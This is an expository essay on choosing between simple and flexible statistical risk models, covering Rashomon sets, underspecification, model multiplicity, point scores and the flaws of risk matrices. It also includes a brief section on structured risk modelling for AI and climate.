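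Typical records of human risk fall short in several ways. The median study in the 2019 medical review had only eight events per predictor. Many predictors are single readings or questionnaire answers, and when two predictors each have a reliability of 0.5, only a quarter of their interaction remains. Some blood proteins are measured more reliably, and flexible models have done better with them. Lending policies and policing also change, which can alter who defaults or is arrested. Even a perfect model of the available records couldn't predict an accident or a sudden job loss.

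Benchmark tables may not closely resemble such data. *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) reports that all 51 TabArena tasks use random splits, so none tests a model in a new environment. The median table has 6,497 rows and 17 predictors. BeyondArena is broader, but 103 of its 142 tasks also use random splits. Neither benchmark covers survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event and is a common way to model medical risk. Both include only data that someone published specifically as a prediction task, and people may be less likely to publish a task when nothing predicts the outcome.

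Some data on ordinary financial risks do meet these conditions, however. On TabArena's bankruptcy and credit card default tables, the linear model trailed the nonlinear models by 0.04 to 0.09 in AUC. Curves and pairwise interactions accounted for nearly all of the difference on the credit card data.

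## Choosing between models that nearly tie

On many medical data sets, a linear score and a flexible model have AUCs within 0.02 of each other, so the analyst has to choose between them on other grounds. When two models are this close, many others usually perform about as well.

### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which several people give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error. If the best small decision tree misclassifies 20% of cases and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every small tree that misclassifies up to 21%.

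*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that a large Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as good as the best, is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose 1% of 100,000 complex models are in this set, and the simple models are a random sample of the 100,000. The chance that none of m simple models is in the set is about 0.99 to the power m, which falls to 1% when m is about 460. The paper gives 526 because its 99% guarantee also accounts for random variation in the training sample.

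They acknowledge that simple models are not a random draw, so they prove a second theorem that instead assumes every good complex model has a simple one close to it. If small changes to a model also change its error only slightly, a large enough set of good models must contain several simple ones. Rudin repeats the closeness condition in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), where she argues that accuracy and simplicity don't conflict if simple functions can represent the complex ones well enough.

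That is a strong assumption for linear scores. No linear score can detect whether two pixels match, even if many neural networks do so equally well. The theorems therefore don't show whether the set of nearly tied models includes the particular simple form an analyst has in mind.

They also don't give a method for finding the simple model. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, the published version of the paper, Semenova, Rudin and Parr note that finding the best linear score with whole-number weights is generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. They suggest running several standard methods first. If all of them predict about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

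### Noise in the outcomes

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) connects large Rashomon sets to noisy outcomes. Part of the reason is that randomly flipped outcomes shrink the gap between models' error rates. Suppose one model misclassifies 10% of cases and another 13%, and then someone flips 20% of the yes-or-no outcomes at random. An error rate of e becomes 0.6e + 0.2, so the two models now misclassify 26% and 27.8%. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.8, so with a tolerance of two points, the second model joins the Rashomon set.

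Boner, Chen and colleagues prove in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* that if a fraction ρ of the outcomes is flipped, a complexity penalty of λ has the same effect on average as a penalty of λ / (1 − 2ρ) on the clean data. For example, if the penalty is one point of error per predictor, a predictor that prevents 1.5 points is worth including. After 20% of the outcomes are flipped, it prevents only 0.9 points, so the best penalised model leaves it out.

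Semenova, Chen and colleagues describe a longer route with four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample.
2. Models then do worse on new cases than on their training data.
3. The analyst notices this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler kind of model.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler kind.

They prove the first step for several kinds of noise. For the second, they prove only that an upper limit on the loss of accuracy rises. The third is a choice by the analyst. They imitated it by flipping outcomes in four data sets and letting cross-validation choose the depth of a decision tree, and more noise led to shallower trees. They prove the fourth for decision trees under some assumptions and show it in experiments on 19 data sets. They say that most of the support for the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets comes from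 experiments.

The fourth step is weaker than it sounds. Ten good models out of 100 are a larger share than 1,000 out of a million, but the larger class still has more good models, and its best one may be better. The case for simplicity rests on the third step, which repeats the earlier variance argument that the simple model predicts better because the data are too noisy to fit the complex one well.

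Flipped outcomes shrink the linear and nonlinear parts of the signal by the same factor, so they don't favour linear models in particular. Measurement error in the predictors does, because it removes the nonlinear part first.

### Equal here, different elsewhere

When models nearly tie, the analyst can choose a simple one, but the tie may not hold on new data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equal accuracy on held-out data from the training environment. They found that such models can behave very differently once deployed.

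They distinguish underspecification from cases where a flaw in the training data causes every accurate model to make the same mistake. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Any model that classified those photographs as accurately as possible would have used the ink, so retraining on them would not have helped. With underspecification, some of the equally accurate models would work elsewhere, but nothing in the training data shows which ones.

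D'Amour and colleagues test for this by training the same model several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the seed for its random starting weights. They compare the versions on subgroups, on data from changed conditions, and on pairs of inputs that differ only in something that shouldn't affect the prediction. If the versions tie on ordinary held-out data but perform differently on these tests, the training procedure is underspecified. They found signs of underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

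Linear scores can be underspecified too. Suppose X and Y have a correlation of 0.9 at one hospital, where the best score is X + 2Y and correlates 0.50 with the outcome. By the earlier formula, 2X + Y correlates 0.49 with it, a difference too small to detect in nearly all held-out samples. At a second hospital, where X and Y are unrelated and X + 2Y still has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, the correlation for 2X + Y falls to 0.40. The flat maximum makes rough weights safe only while the correlations between predictors stay the same. Lin and colleagues likewise warn that near-ties in training don't make the simplest model the best choice in a new environment.

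### Equal on average, different for one patient

*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the predictions of near-equal models can differ for the same person. The study compared 19 methods for predicting the risk of heart disease or stroke within ten years, using the records of 3.66 million patients at 391 English general practices. The methods included random forests, neural networks, logistic regression and QRISK3, a Cox regression score developed on British patients. All had a C-index of about 0.87.

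Patients with a risk of about 10% (9.5–10.5%) according to QRISK3 had risks of 2.9–9.2% according to one random forest and 2.4–7.2% according to one neural network. QRISK3 put 223,815 patients above 7.5%, a possible threshold for treatment, but another model would put 57.8% of them below it. Of the 691,664 patients QRISK3 put at or below 7.5%, 13.6% would move above it.

Many patients died or changed practice before the ten years were over, and much of this disagreement arose because most of the machine learning models counted them as free of disease. Suppose 1,000 patients have a ten-year risk of 10%, and half of them leave after five years. The records will show about 50 cases among those who stay and 25 among those who leave, so the risk appears to be 7.5%. Li and colleagues found that models with this flaw substantially underestimated risk. The C-index didn't detect this error because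 lowering every patient's predicted risk doesn't change their ranking.

Correcting the flaw would not remove all the disagreement, because when Li and colleagues excluded the patients who had left early, the predicted risks changed in size but still varied widely between models. They recommend checking how consistent near-equal models are before doctors use one. They also prefer explainable survival models such as QRISK3. Their results support using survival models, which handle early departures correctly, but not the preference for explainable ones, since an explainable model can still be one of many that disagree.

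Near-equal models sometimes agree much more often. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 near-equal point scores to predict whether people released from Catalan prisons would be sentenced to prison again within five years. Two scores picked at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time. That figure would be only 54% for 78 scores that were each right 65% of the time and whose errors overlapped as little as possible. All 78 scores agreed about nearly 70% of people. The weights differed a lot from score to score, but the predictions differed mostly for people close to the cut-off.

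For those people, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest of the 78 scores, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Among people released in 2019, this cut the false alarm rate for those who did not return to prison from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of returns that were missed from 17% to 31%. Overall accuracy improved partly because of the training data, in which about 55% of people returned to prison, compared with 29% in 2019. Models trained on such data predict too many returns, so almost any rule that lowers the scores would improve accuracy.

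*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) describes a similar check that analysts can run on their own data. They resample the training data, vary the settings and random seeds, keep every model with high accuracy, and count how often those models' predictions for each person conflict.

### Building a point score

A point score is a linear score with small whole-number weights, so that someone can add it up by hand. The usual way to build one has four steps:

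1. **Choose the predictors.** Experts list a few that are reliable and available when the decision is made, ideally before anyone looks at the outcomes.
2. **Fit the weights with a penalty**, for example by ridge logistic regression.
3. **Round the weights** to whole numbers.
4. **Check the calibration.** The analyst converts each total into a probability and compares it with what happened to new cases.

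Suppose a hospital wants to predict emergency readmission from five yes-or-no facts. The penalised weights are 1.0 for an emergency admission in the past year, and 0.4 each for being over 75, having kidney disease, living alone and taking ten or more medicines. The constant is −3. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each fact is true of half the patients and unrelated to the others.

| Method | Points | Correlation with the fitted score |
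|---|---|---|
| Round the weights as they stand | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.781 |
| Search every combination of 0 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.908 |
| Double the weights, then round | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.994 |
| Search every combination of 0 to 3 | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.996 |

Plain rounding drops four predictors that matter together but not much individually. A search that changes one weight at a time would stop at the same weights, because adding just one of the four lowers the correlation to 0.773. Searching all the combinations avoids this, but so does multiplying the weights by a few different constants before rounding, which takes seconds. In this example, the full search does almost no better than that.

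The doubled and rounded score runs from 0 to 6. The analyst now fits two numbers, a constant (about −3.05) and a value per point (about 0.45).

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of readmission | 5% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 22% | 31% | 41% |

Two points mean a predicted risk of 10%, whether they come from a past admission or from age and kidney disease. The original weights gave 12% for a past admission and 10% for age and kidney disease. If 22% of new patients with three points are readmitted instead of the predicted 15%, and readmission rates at other totals are also higher than predicted, the analyst can refit the two numbers that convert total points into risk and keep the points for each predictor.

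A calibration check on totals can miss errors that cancel out. Very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, so a score that assumes a straight-line relation between blood pressure and risk gets both extremes wrong. Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory (2026), in *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?*, sort patients into a six-by-six grid by their ranks on the two strongest predictors, then compare actual and predicted events in each cell. If the model misses a curve, the errors form a stripe across the grid. If it misses an interaction, it predicts too few events in two diagonally opposite corners and too many in the other two. Among 8,873 seriously ill inpatients, the grid showed U-shaped risks for blood pressure and breathing rate that a calibration curve did not show. A point score can handle such risks by giving points for both extremes.

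Methods that search for whole-number weights directly are most useful when there are many predictors and extra rules the score must follow. Singh and Castillo had 43 predictors and allowed 13 weights for each, which gives about 10⁴⁸ combinations. They used an optimisation program called SLIM, which searches for the score with the fewest classification errors and can rule out large groups of combinations without trying them. They also required that no warning sign lower the score. The program ran for four hours from each of ten starting points and never proved that it had found the best score, though most of the improvement came in the first half hour.

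On people released in 2019, the scores had a balanced accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 70.7% for boosted trees. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages correct among those who returned to prison and those who didn't. On the training data, the trees had led by 2.3 points. The logistic regression that the prisons actually use reached only 55.3%, but it had far less training data. It also missed 84% of returns, which suggests a badly placed cut-off. Singh and Castillo's study shows that a point score can nearly match boosted trees, but it doesn't show that direct search beats rounding, because they didn't test rounded regression weights. SLIM minimises errors at a single cut-off, so its totals still have to be converted into probabilities.

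### A ladder of models

An analyst can find out how much complexity is worthwhile by fitting models from simplest to most complex. The first predicts the average outcome for everyone. The second is a linear score, the third adds up a curve for each predictor, the fourth adds a few interactions to the third, and the fifth is fully flexible. The analyst should tune each with equal care.

The test cases should come from whole hospitals, years or regions that the models haven't seen. With four hospitals, the analyst trains on three, tests on the fourth, and repeats this until each hospital has served as the test set. The analyst has to do all tuning and data preparation using only the three training hospitals, or leakage from the test hospital will make the complex models look better than they are. The table shows invented squared errors.

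| Model | Random split | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Hospital D | Mean of A–D | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Linear score | 0.140 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.143 | 0.146 |
| Curves | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.143 |
| Curves and a few interactions | 0.135 | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.146 | 0.140 | 0.146 |
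| Fully flexible | 0.131 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.136 | 0.157 | 0.142 | 0.157 |

The fully flexible model does best on the random split and at three of the four hospitals, but at Hospital D it hardly beats predicting the average outcome. Adding curves improves on the linear score by 0.003 at every hospital. Adding interactions improves performance by another 0.001 at three hospitals but reduces it by 0.003 at Hospital D. Most analysts would choose the model with curves here, and would also try to find out what is different about Hospital D. If its staff record one predictor in different units, the flexible model may be worth reconsidering.

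Four hospitals are a small sample, even if they have 100,000 patients between them, and a model may perform worse at the next hospital than at any of these four. The flexible model should also be trained with several random seeds, since one version might do well at Hospital D by luck.

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) separates two sources of uncertainty in a model's results on new patients, the limited training sample and the limited test sample. In its case study, the training sample accounted for 12% of the uncertainty in squared error but 78% of the uncertainty in the calibration slope. More test patients would have reduced the uncertainty in squared error, but a more certain slope would have needed more training patients.

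### Does the gain change decisions?

A lower squared error matters only if it leads to better decisions. Net benefit, the measure used earlier for the diabetes model, can show whether it does. At a treatment threshold of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding one case. Sadatsafavi and colleagues compare each model with treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is better.

| Policy | Patients treated | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 |
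|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 120 | 880 | 22.2 |
| Linear score | 400 | 95 | 305 | 61.1 |
| Flexible model | 390 | 97 | 293 | 64.4 |

The linear score adds 38.9 to the better default, and the flexible model adds another 3.3, which is equivalent to finding 3.3 more cases per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms. If the flexible model needs a blood test that the linear score doesn't, the hospital would do about 300 tests for each extra case, and can judge whether that is worth the money.

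The totals don't show how many patients are affected. Suppose both models select the same 350 patients, the linear score alone selects another 50, and the flexible model alone selects another 40. The choice of model then changes the treatment of 90 people. Five of the 50 and seven of the 40 have the event, a difference that could easily be chance, so the hospital would need many more patients to know whether the gain is real. The calculation also has to be repeated for the held-out hospitals, especially the worst one.

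### Transparency, upkeep and gaming

When two models remain close after these tests, other differences between them can settle the choice. A point score lets the person being scored check the facts and the arithmetic. Singh and Castillo point out that prisoners and staff usually can't see the rule behind a risk score, so they can't tell whether an equally accurate rule would have treated them more leniently. A published sum shows how the score was calculated, but not that the weights represent causes or are the only reasonable ones.

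A point score is easier to maintain mainly because it needs fewer predictors and less software. Refitting a constant and a slope takes the same few hundred local cases for any model. Waiting for outcomes is often the slowest part, and a simpler model doesn't shorten the wait. In Catalonia, for example, nobody can be counted as staying out of prison until five years after release.

A short public list of points is also easier to game. A borrower who knows that having three credit cards loses them a point can close one without becoming safer. Secrecy only partly prevents this, since banks lowered their own capital requirements through complicated internal models. It helps more to choose predictors that are hard to fake, or that people can improve only by lowering their real risk. Rules about direction also help, and they can be used in complex models too. Singh and Castillo applied such a rule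 to their boosted trees, so a new warning sign could never lower anyone's predicted risk.

These reasons favor the simpler model in a tie, but they don't justify giving up a gain that persists. Even a net benefit of 3.3 per 1,000 is equivalent to finding 3,300 additional cases a year among a million patients. The cost of building and checking a complex model grows much more slowly than the number of people it serves. A simple model can also harm patients when it misses an interaction, because its errors then fall on the same kind of patient every time.

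According to the Rashomon argument, a good simple model may exist and is worth looking for. If a careful search that includes curves, transformed predictors and a few interactions finds no simple model that predicts as well as the complex one at any held-out hospital, that is good evidence that the problem needs the complex model.

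## Scoring risks that have no record of outcomes

Analysts need a record of past outcomes to fit a model's weights or to test the model on a held-out hospital. Nobody has such a record for a new kind of reactor or a disaster that has never happened. An analyst can still build an improper linear model for these risks. Experts choose the predictors and say whether each one raises or lowers the risk, and the analyst gives every predictor the same weight.

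When nobody can measure an outcome, Dawes suggests standardising the predictors and adding them up instead of relying on intuition. For example, a graduate school might want to know which applicants will have fulfilling careers, but it has no precise definition of a fulfilling career and would have to wait at least 20 years to find out. It can reasonably assume that intelligence, past achievement and a talent for impressing colleagues all help, and it can use test scores, grades and letters of recommendation as rough measures of them.

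Because of the flat maximum, the school needn't spend long debating weights if the predictors broadly agree. But scores that agree with each other could all be poor predictors of a good career, and the school would need records of outcomes to find out.

### The Denver police bullets

In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. The police said people hit by the old bullets were too often still able to shoot back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new bullets would cause far worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts to support them, and argued for or against particular bullets.

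Dawes describes how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated the question of what a bullet should do from the question of what each bullet does:

1. Policymakers named three things that mattered to them: stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso can't return fire), the chance of serious injury, and the chance of harm to bystanders.
2. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three.
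3. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones.

The bullet chosen this way had more stopping effectiveness than the existing one and posed less risk of injury to the person hit or to bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point bullet the department had recommended. The city council accepted it, and the police adopted it.

The new bullet was better than the old one in all three respects, so any positive weights would have favoured it. The choice among the other candidates is less clear. Dawes notes in a footnote that only eight bullets were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping effectiveness and harm and better on one of them. Any positive weights would have picked one of those eight.

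Among the eight, however, a bullet that stops people more effectively is always more harmful too, so the choice depends entirely on the weights. Giving the three ratings equal weight counted harm about twice, because the ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost identical. Both depend largely on how deeply a bullet penetrates. The method settled a political dispute and ruled out plainly inferior bullets, but it couldn't show that the winner was the best of the eight.

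### Probability times harm

Risk analysts usually define risk as probability multiplied by harm. Probability and harm are often negatively correlated, partly because people work hardest to make the most harmful events rare. The choice of weights matters most when the inputs are negatively correlated.

Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a risk matrix used by the US Army. A risk matrix is a table that assigns each hazard a priority based on its likelihood and consequences. In this one, likelihood runs from 1 (almost never) to 5 (almost certain), and consequence from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). Wall describes the scores as products, but the numbers in the table are weighted sums:

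score = 0.4 × likelihood + 0.6 × consequence

The table below applies this formula to two invented hazards.

| Hazard | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Likelihood | Consequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor flood | 95% | $100,000 | $95,000 | 5 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Dam failure | 0.1% | $1 billion | $1,000,000 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |

The score ranks the flood above the dam failure, although the dam failure's expected loss is more than ten times as large. A dam failure would cost 10,000 times as much as a flood but is only two steps higher on the consequence scale. The flood is 950 times as likely, which puts it four steps higher on the likelihood scale.

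Raising the weight on consequence to 0.7 puts the dam first, by 3.1 to 2.9. But suppose the dam is smaller and its failure would cost $50 million. Its expected loss is then $50,000, so the flood should come first again. If $50 million also counts as catastrophic, the ratings stay the same, and no choice of weights gives the right order in both cases. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in an oil-industry magazine, describes a matrix whose top category starts at $20 million, so a $20 million loss would get the same rating as one of $50 billion.

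### Matrices that do worse than chance

Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share, perhaps under 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequency and severity are negatively correlated, following a matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the example behind this claim. In the example, frequency equals a constant minus severity. A two-by-two matrix rates a hazard as low risk if both are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are high. The table uses a constant of 0.75 and counts values of 0.5 or more as high.

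| Frequency | Severity | Risk (product) | Matrix rating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium | 0.75 |

Every hazard that the matrix rates as medium here has a smaller risk than every hazard it rates as low, so whenever it rates two hazards differently, it ranks them in the wrong order. A coin toss would rank them correctly half the time. An equally weighted sum gives every hazard the same score, so it can't rank them.

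Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells a more practical example from Cox. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the second would get a higher severity rating and so a higher priority.

Better design can't remove the problem completely. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that hazards with the same risk lie along a curve, while the cells of a matrix are rectangles, so the cell edges never match the curve. Cox proposed three modest conditions for a sensible matrix. One is that every hazard with the top rating should have a larger risk than every hazard with the bottom rating. He proved that a matrix meeting all three must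 give the bottom rating to its entire lowest-probability row, however severe the harm.

A risk matrix can rate a rare catastrophe below a hazard that poses less risk, which is a serious drawback for anyone screening for such catastrophes. Suppose a three-by-three matrix divides probability and harm, each from 0 to 1, into equal thirds. A hazard with a probability of 0.3 and the maximum harm of 1 has a risk (probability times harm) of 0.30 but gets the bottom rating. A hazard with 0.4 for both has a risk of only 0.16 but gets the middle rating.

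It is less clear how often matrices fail this badly in practice. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox wrote that matrices can be very useful when probability and harm are positively correlated, but that negative correlation "may be common in practice". Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, yet every infection rated medium risk had a larger calculated risk than any rated low. The researchers found errors only after adding invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data.

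The test was small and included no high risks, probably because blood services had already reduced them. The low category also contained risks that differed by a factor of about 1,000. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

### Adding and multiplying ratings

Douglas Hubbard is one of the best-known critics of scores built from ordinal ratings, such as 1 to 5, which give an order but no amounts. He wrote *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010) with Evans, and Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) summarises his earlier case against these scores. A rating of 4 need not mean twice as much as a rating of 2, and people give a 3 or a 4 about 75% of the time on a five-point scale. If an analyst multiplies two such ratings that are unrelated, over half of all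 hazards score 9, 12 or 16.

Hubbard thinks many decisions based on these scores are far worse than unaided judgement would have been. In a comment on the post, he adds that even useless methods can convince their users that they work. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, whose paper JPT summarises, found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions. That lack of evidence is a good reason not to rely on the matrices, but it doesn't show that they usually make decisions worse.

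Hubbard exempts Dawes's linear models because they use real measurements and researchers check their predictions against outcomes. The Denver score meets only part of this standard. The experts rated definite physical effects, but nobody checked the resulting choice against later shootings.

Multiplying ratings can also make the ranking of two hazards depend on whether 1 is the best or the worst rating. Of the 30 oil-industry papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, five used 1 as the worst rating, and the rest did the opposite. Suppose that, on five-point scales where 1 is the best rating, hazard A has a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 1, and hazard B has 2 and 3. Their products are 4 and 6, so B looks riskier. If 1 is the worst rating, the same judgements become 2 and 5 for A and 4 and 3 for B. The products are now 10 and 12, and the lower number is worse, so A looks riskier. Adding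 the ratings avoids this reversal.

Adding ordinal ratings is a rough way of multiplying the quantities they stand for if every step on both scales represents the same multiple, such as ten times as much, because the ratings then work like logarithms. Krisper objects to any arithmetic on ordinal ratings because they record only an order, but that objection is too strict for scales like these. The scales that Vatanpour and colleagues used, with six levels of frequency and five of severity, have this property. The table numbers those levels from 1 and applies both methods to some of the infections.

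| Infection | Frequency | Severity (judged) | Calculated risk | Ratings added | Ratings multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr virus | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 8 | 12 |
| TT virus | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| HIV | 0.000001 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 6 | 5 |
| Hepatitis B | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 5 | 6 |
| Hepatitis C | 0.000004 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 4 | 3 |

The sums put all 12 infections in the order of their calculated risks, apart from some ties. The products give hepatitis B the same score as TT virus, which has 300 times the calculated risk. (All of this depends on the severities, which the researchers judged in powers of ten.)

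Dawes's usual advice to standardise the predictors would make this score worse. Frequency varies more than severity in these data, so dividing each logarithm by its standard deviation gives severity about 1.6 times the weight of frequency. HIV then ranks above TT virus, although its calculated risk is one-thirtieth as large. Because risk is defined as probability times harm, each unstandardised logarithm should have a weight of 1.

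An expert who can place a hazard on such a scale can usually also give a rough range of numbers, as Krisper recommends. If the chance of an accident is between 0.1% and 1% a year and the loss would be between $10 million and $1 billion, the expected loss is between $10,000 and $10 million a year. That range may be too wide to rank the accident against other hazards, but it shows the uncertainty that a single coloured cell would hide.

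### Modelling the scenarios

A more detailed alternative is to model how the harm could come about. Wall argues that experts are more useful for building such models than for rating risks. In his earthquake example, geologists estimate how often earthquakes occur and how strong they are, while engineers and insurers estimate the damage at each strength. A computer then simulates the next 20 years many times to produce a range of possible costs, so nobody has to judge the overall risk directly.

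A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor overheats only if its main pump and its backup both fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of overheating that year is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Even if no reactor of this design has ever overheated, engineers may have records of many pump failures to estimate the 1% from. A critic can dispute the 1% without rejecting the rest of the model.

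The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large study of this kind. Its accident scenarios were useful even though its overall risk estimates were unreliable. It attributed much of the risk to small leaks and human error, while regulators had focused on large pipe breaks. Reviewers criticised the study for understating its uncertainty, and the commission withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

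A scenario model can be badly wrong even if every number in it is right. Suppose the two pumps share a power supply that has a 0.1% chance of failing each year. The chance of overheating is then about 0.11%, or 11 times the original estimate. Similarly, at Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the plant's backup generators. The estimate will also be too low if the model leaves out a way the accident could happen.

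In a long chain of conditional probabilities, where each step assumes the earlier ones have happened, errors in the same direction compound. If experts underestimate each of six steps by a fifth, the final probability is 26% of what it should be. Equally weighted scores also rest on structural assumptions, since they leave out interactions and any predictor the experts didn't think of. These errors are harder to notice because the scores aren't presented as probabilities.

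### Climate models and AI models

Climate researchers have reason to prefer simpler models for some questions because they can run them more times. *Simpler models may be better for determining some climate risk* (Messer, 2020) reports this argument from Casey Helgeson and colleagues at Penn State. Estimating uncertainty takes many runs with different assumptions, especially for rare events such as extreme floods, but the most detailed climate models need so much supercomputer time that researchers can run them only a limited number of times.

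Suppose an outcome occurs in one run out of 1,000. A researcher who can do only 100 runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With 100,000 runs of a simpler model, the outcome would appear about 100 times, enough to estimate its probability to within about 10% (one standard error). But this is only the outcome's probability in the model. If the model leaves out a process that causes floods, more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The simpler model is a smaller simulation, which can still include curved relationships and interactions, so this is not a reason to prefer linear scores.

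In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue for more structure in estimates of AI risk. They note that most public estimates measure what an AI system can do, such as how well it performs on a test. They treat this as only one input to a risk model, because harm also depends on who uses the system, what they target and how the attack unfolds. They want developers to set out each path from hazard to harm and estimate how likely each step is, including how the steps depend on each other. One suitable tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it.

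A risk estimate can depend heavily on whether the model accounts for a fix arriving before a failure. In an invented example, a dangerous AI failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, and engineers have a 4% chance each year of finding a permanent fix. A model that leaves out the fix puts the chance of failure within 50 years at about 40%, while one that includes it gives about 19%.

The climate researchers' reason for simplicity doesn't apply to most models like this one, because a computer can run them thousands of times in seconds. AI risk models are limited instead by the evidence for their scenarios and probabilities. Touzet and colleagues say researchers still need to validate the link between laboratory tests and real-world risk. They also recommend structured methods for collecting expert estimates, and regular updates as new tests and incidents come in.

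### Why comparisons of fitted models don't settle the choice

The evidence that linear scores often match flexible models doesn't automatically apply to a choice between an equally weighted score and a scenario model. Flexible models can overfit small samples, but a scenario model of an unprecedented disaster can't, because there are no past cases to fit it to. Its extra detail helps if each step has separate evidence, as with the pumps, but can make the estimate worse if each step is another guess.

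Dawes's comparisons don't show that the equally weighted score is better either, since all of them used outcomes that researchers could check. An unprecedented risk has no new cases for comparing the two approaches. Researchers could instead apply both to older hazards, using only what experts knew at the time, and see which gave better warnings. But those hazards would have to be common enough to have a record, and experts may know much more about them than about a disaster that has never happened.
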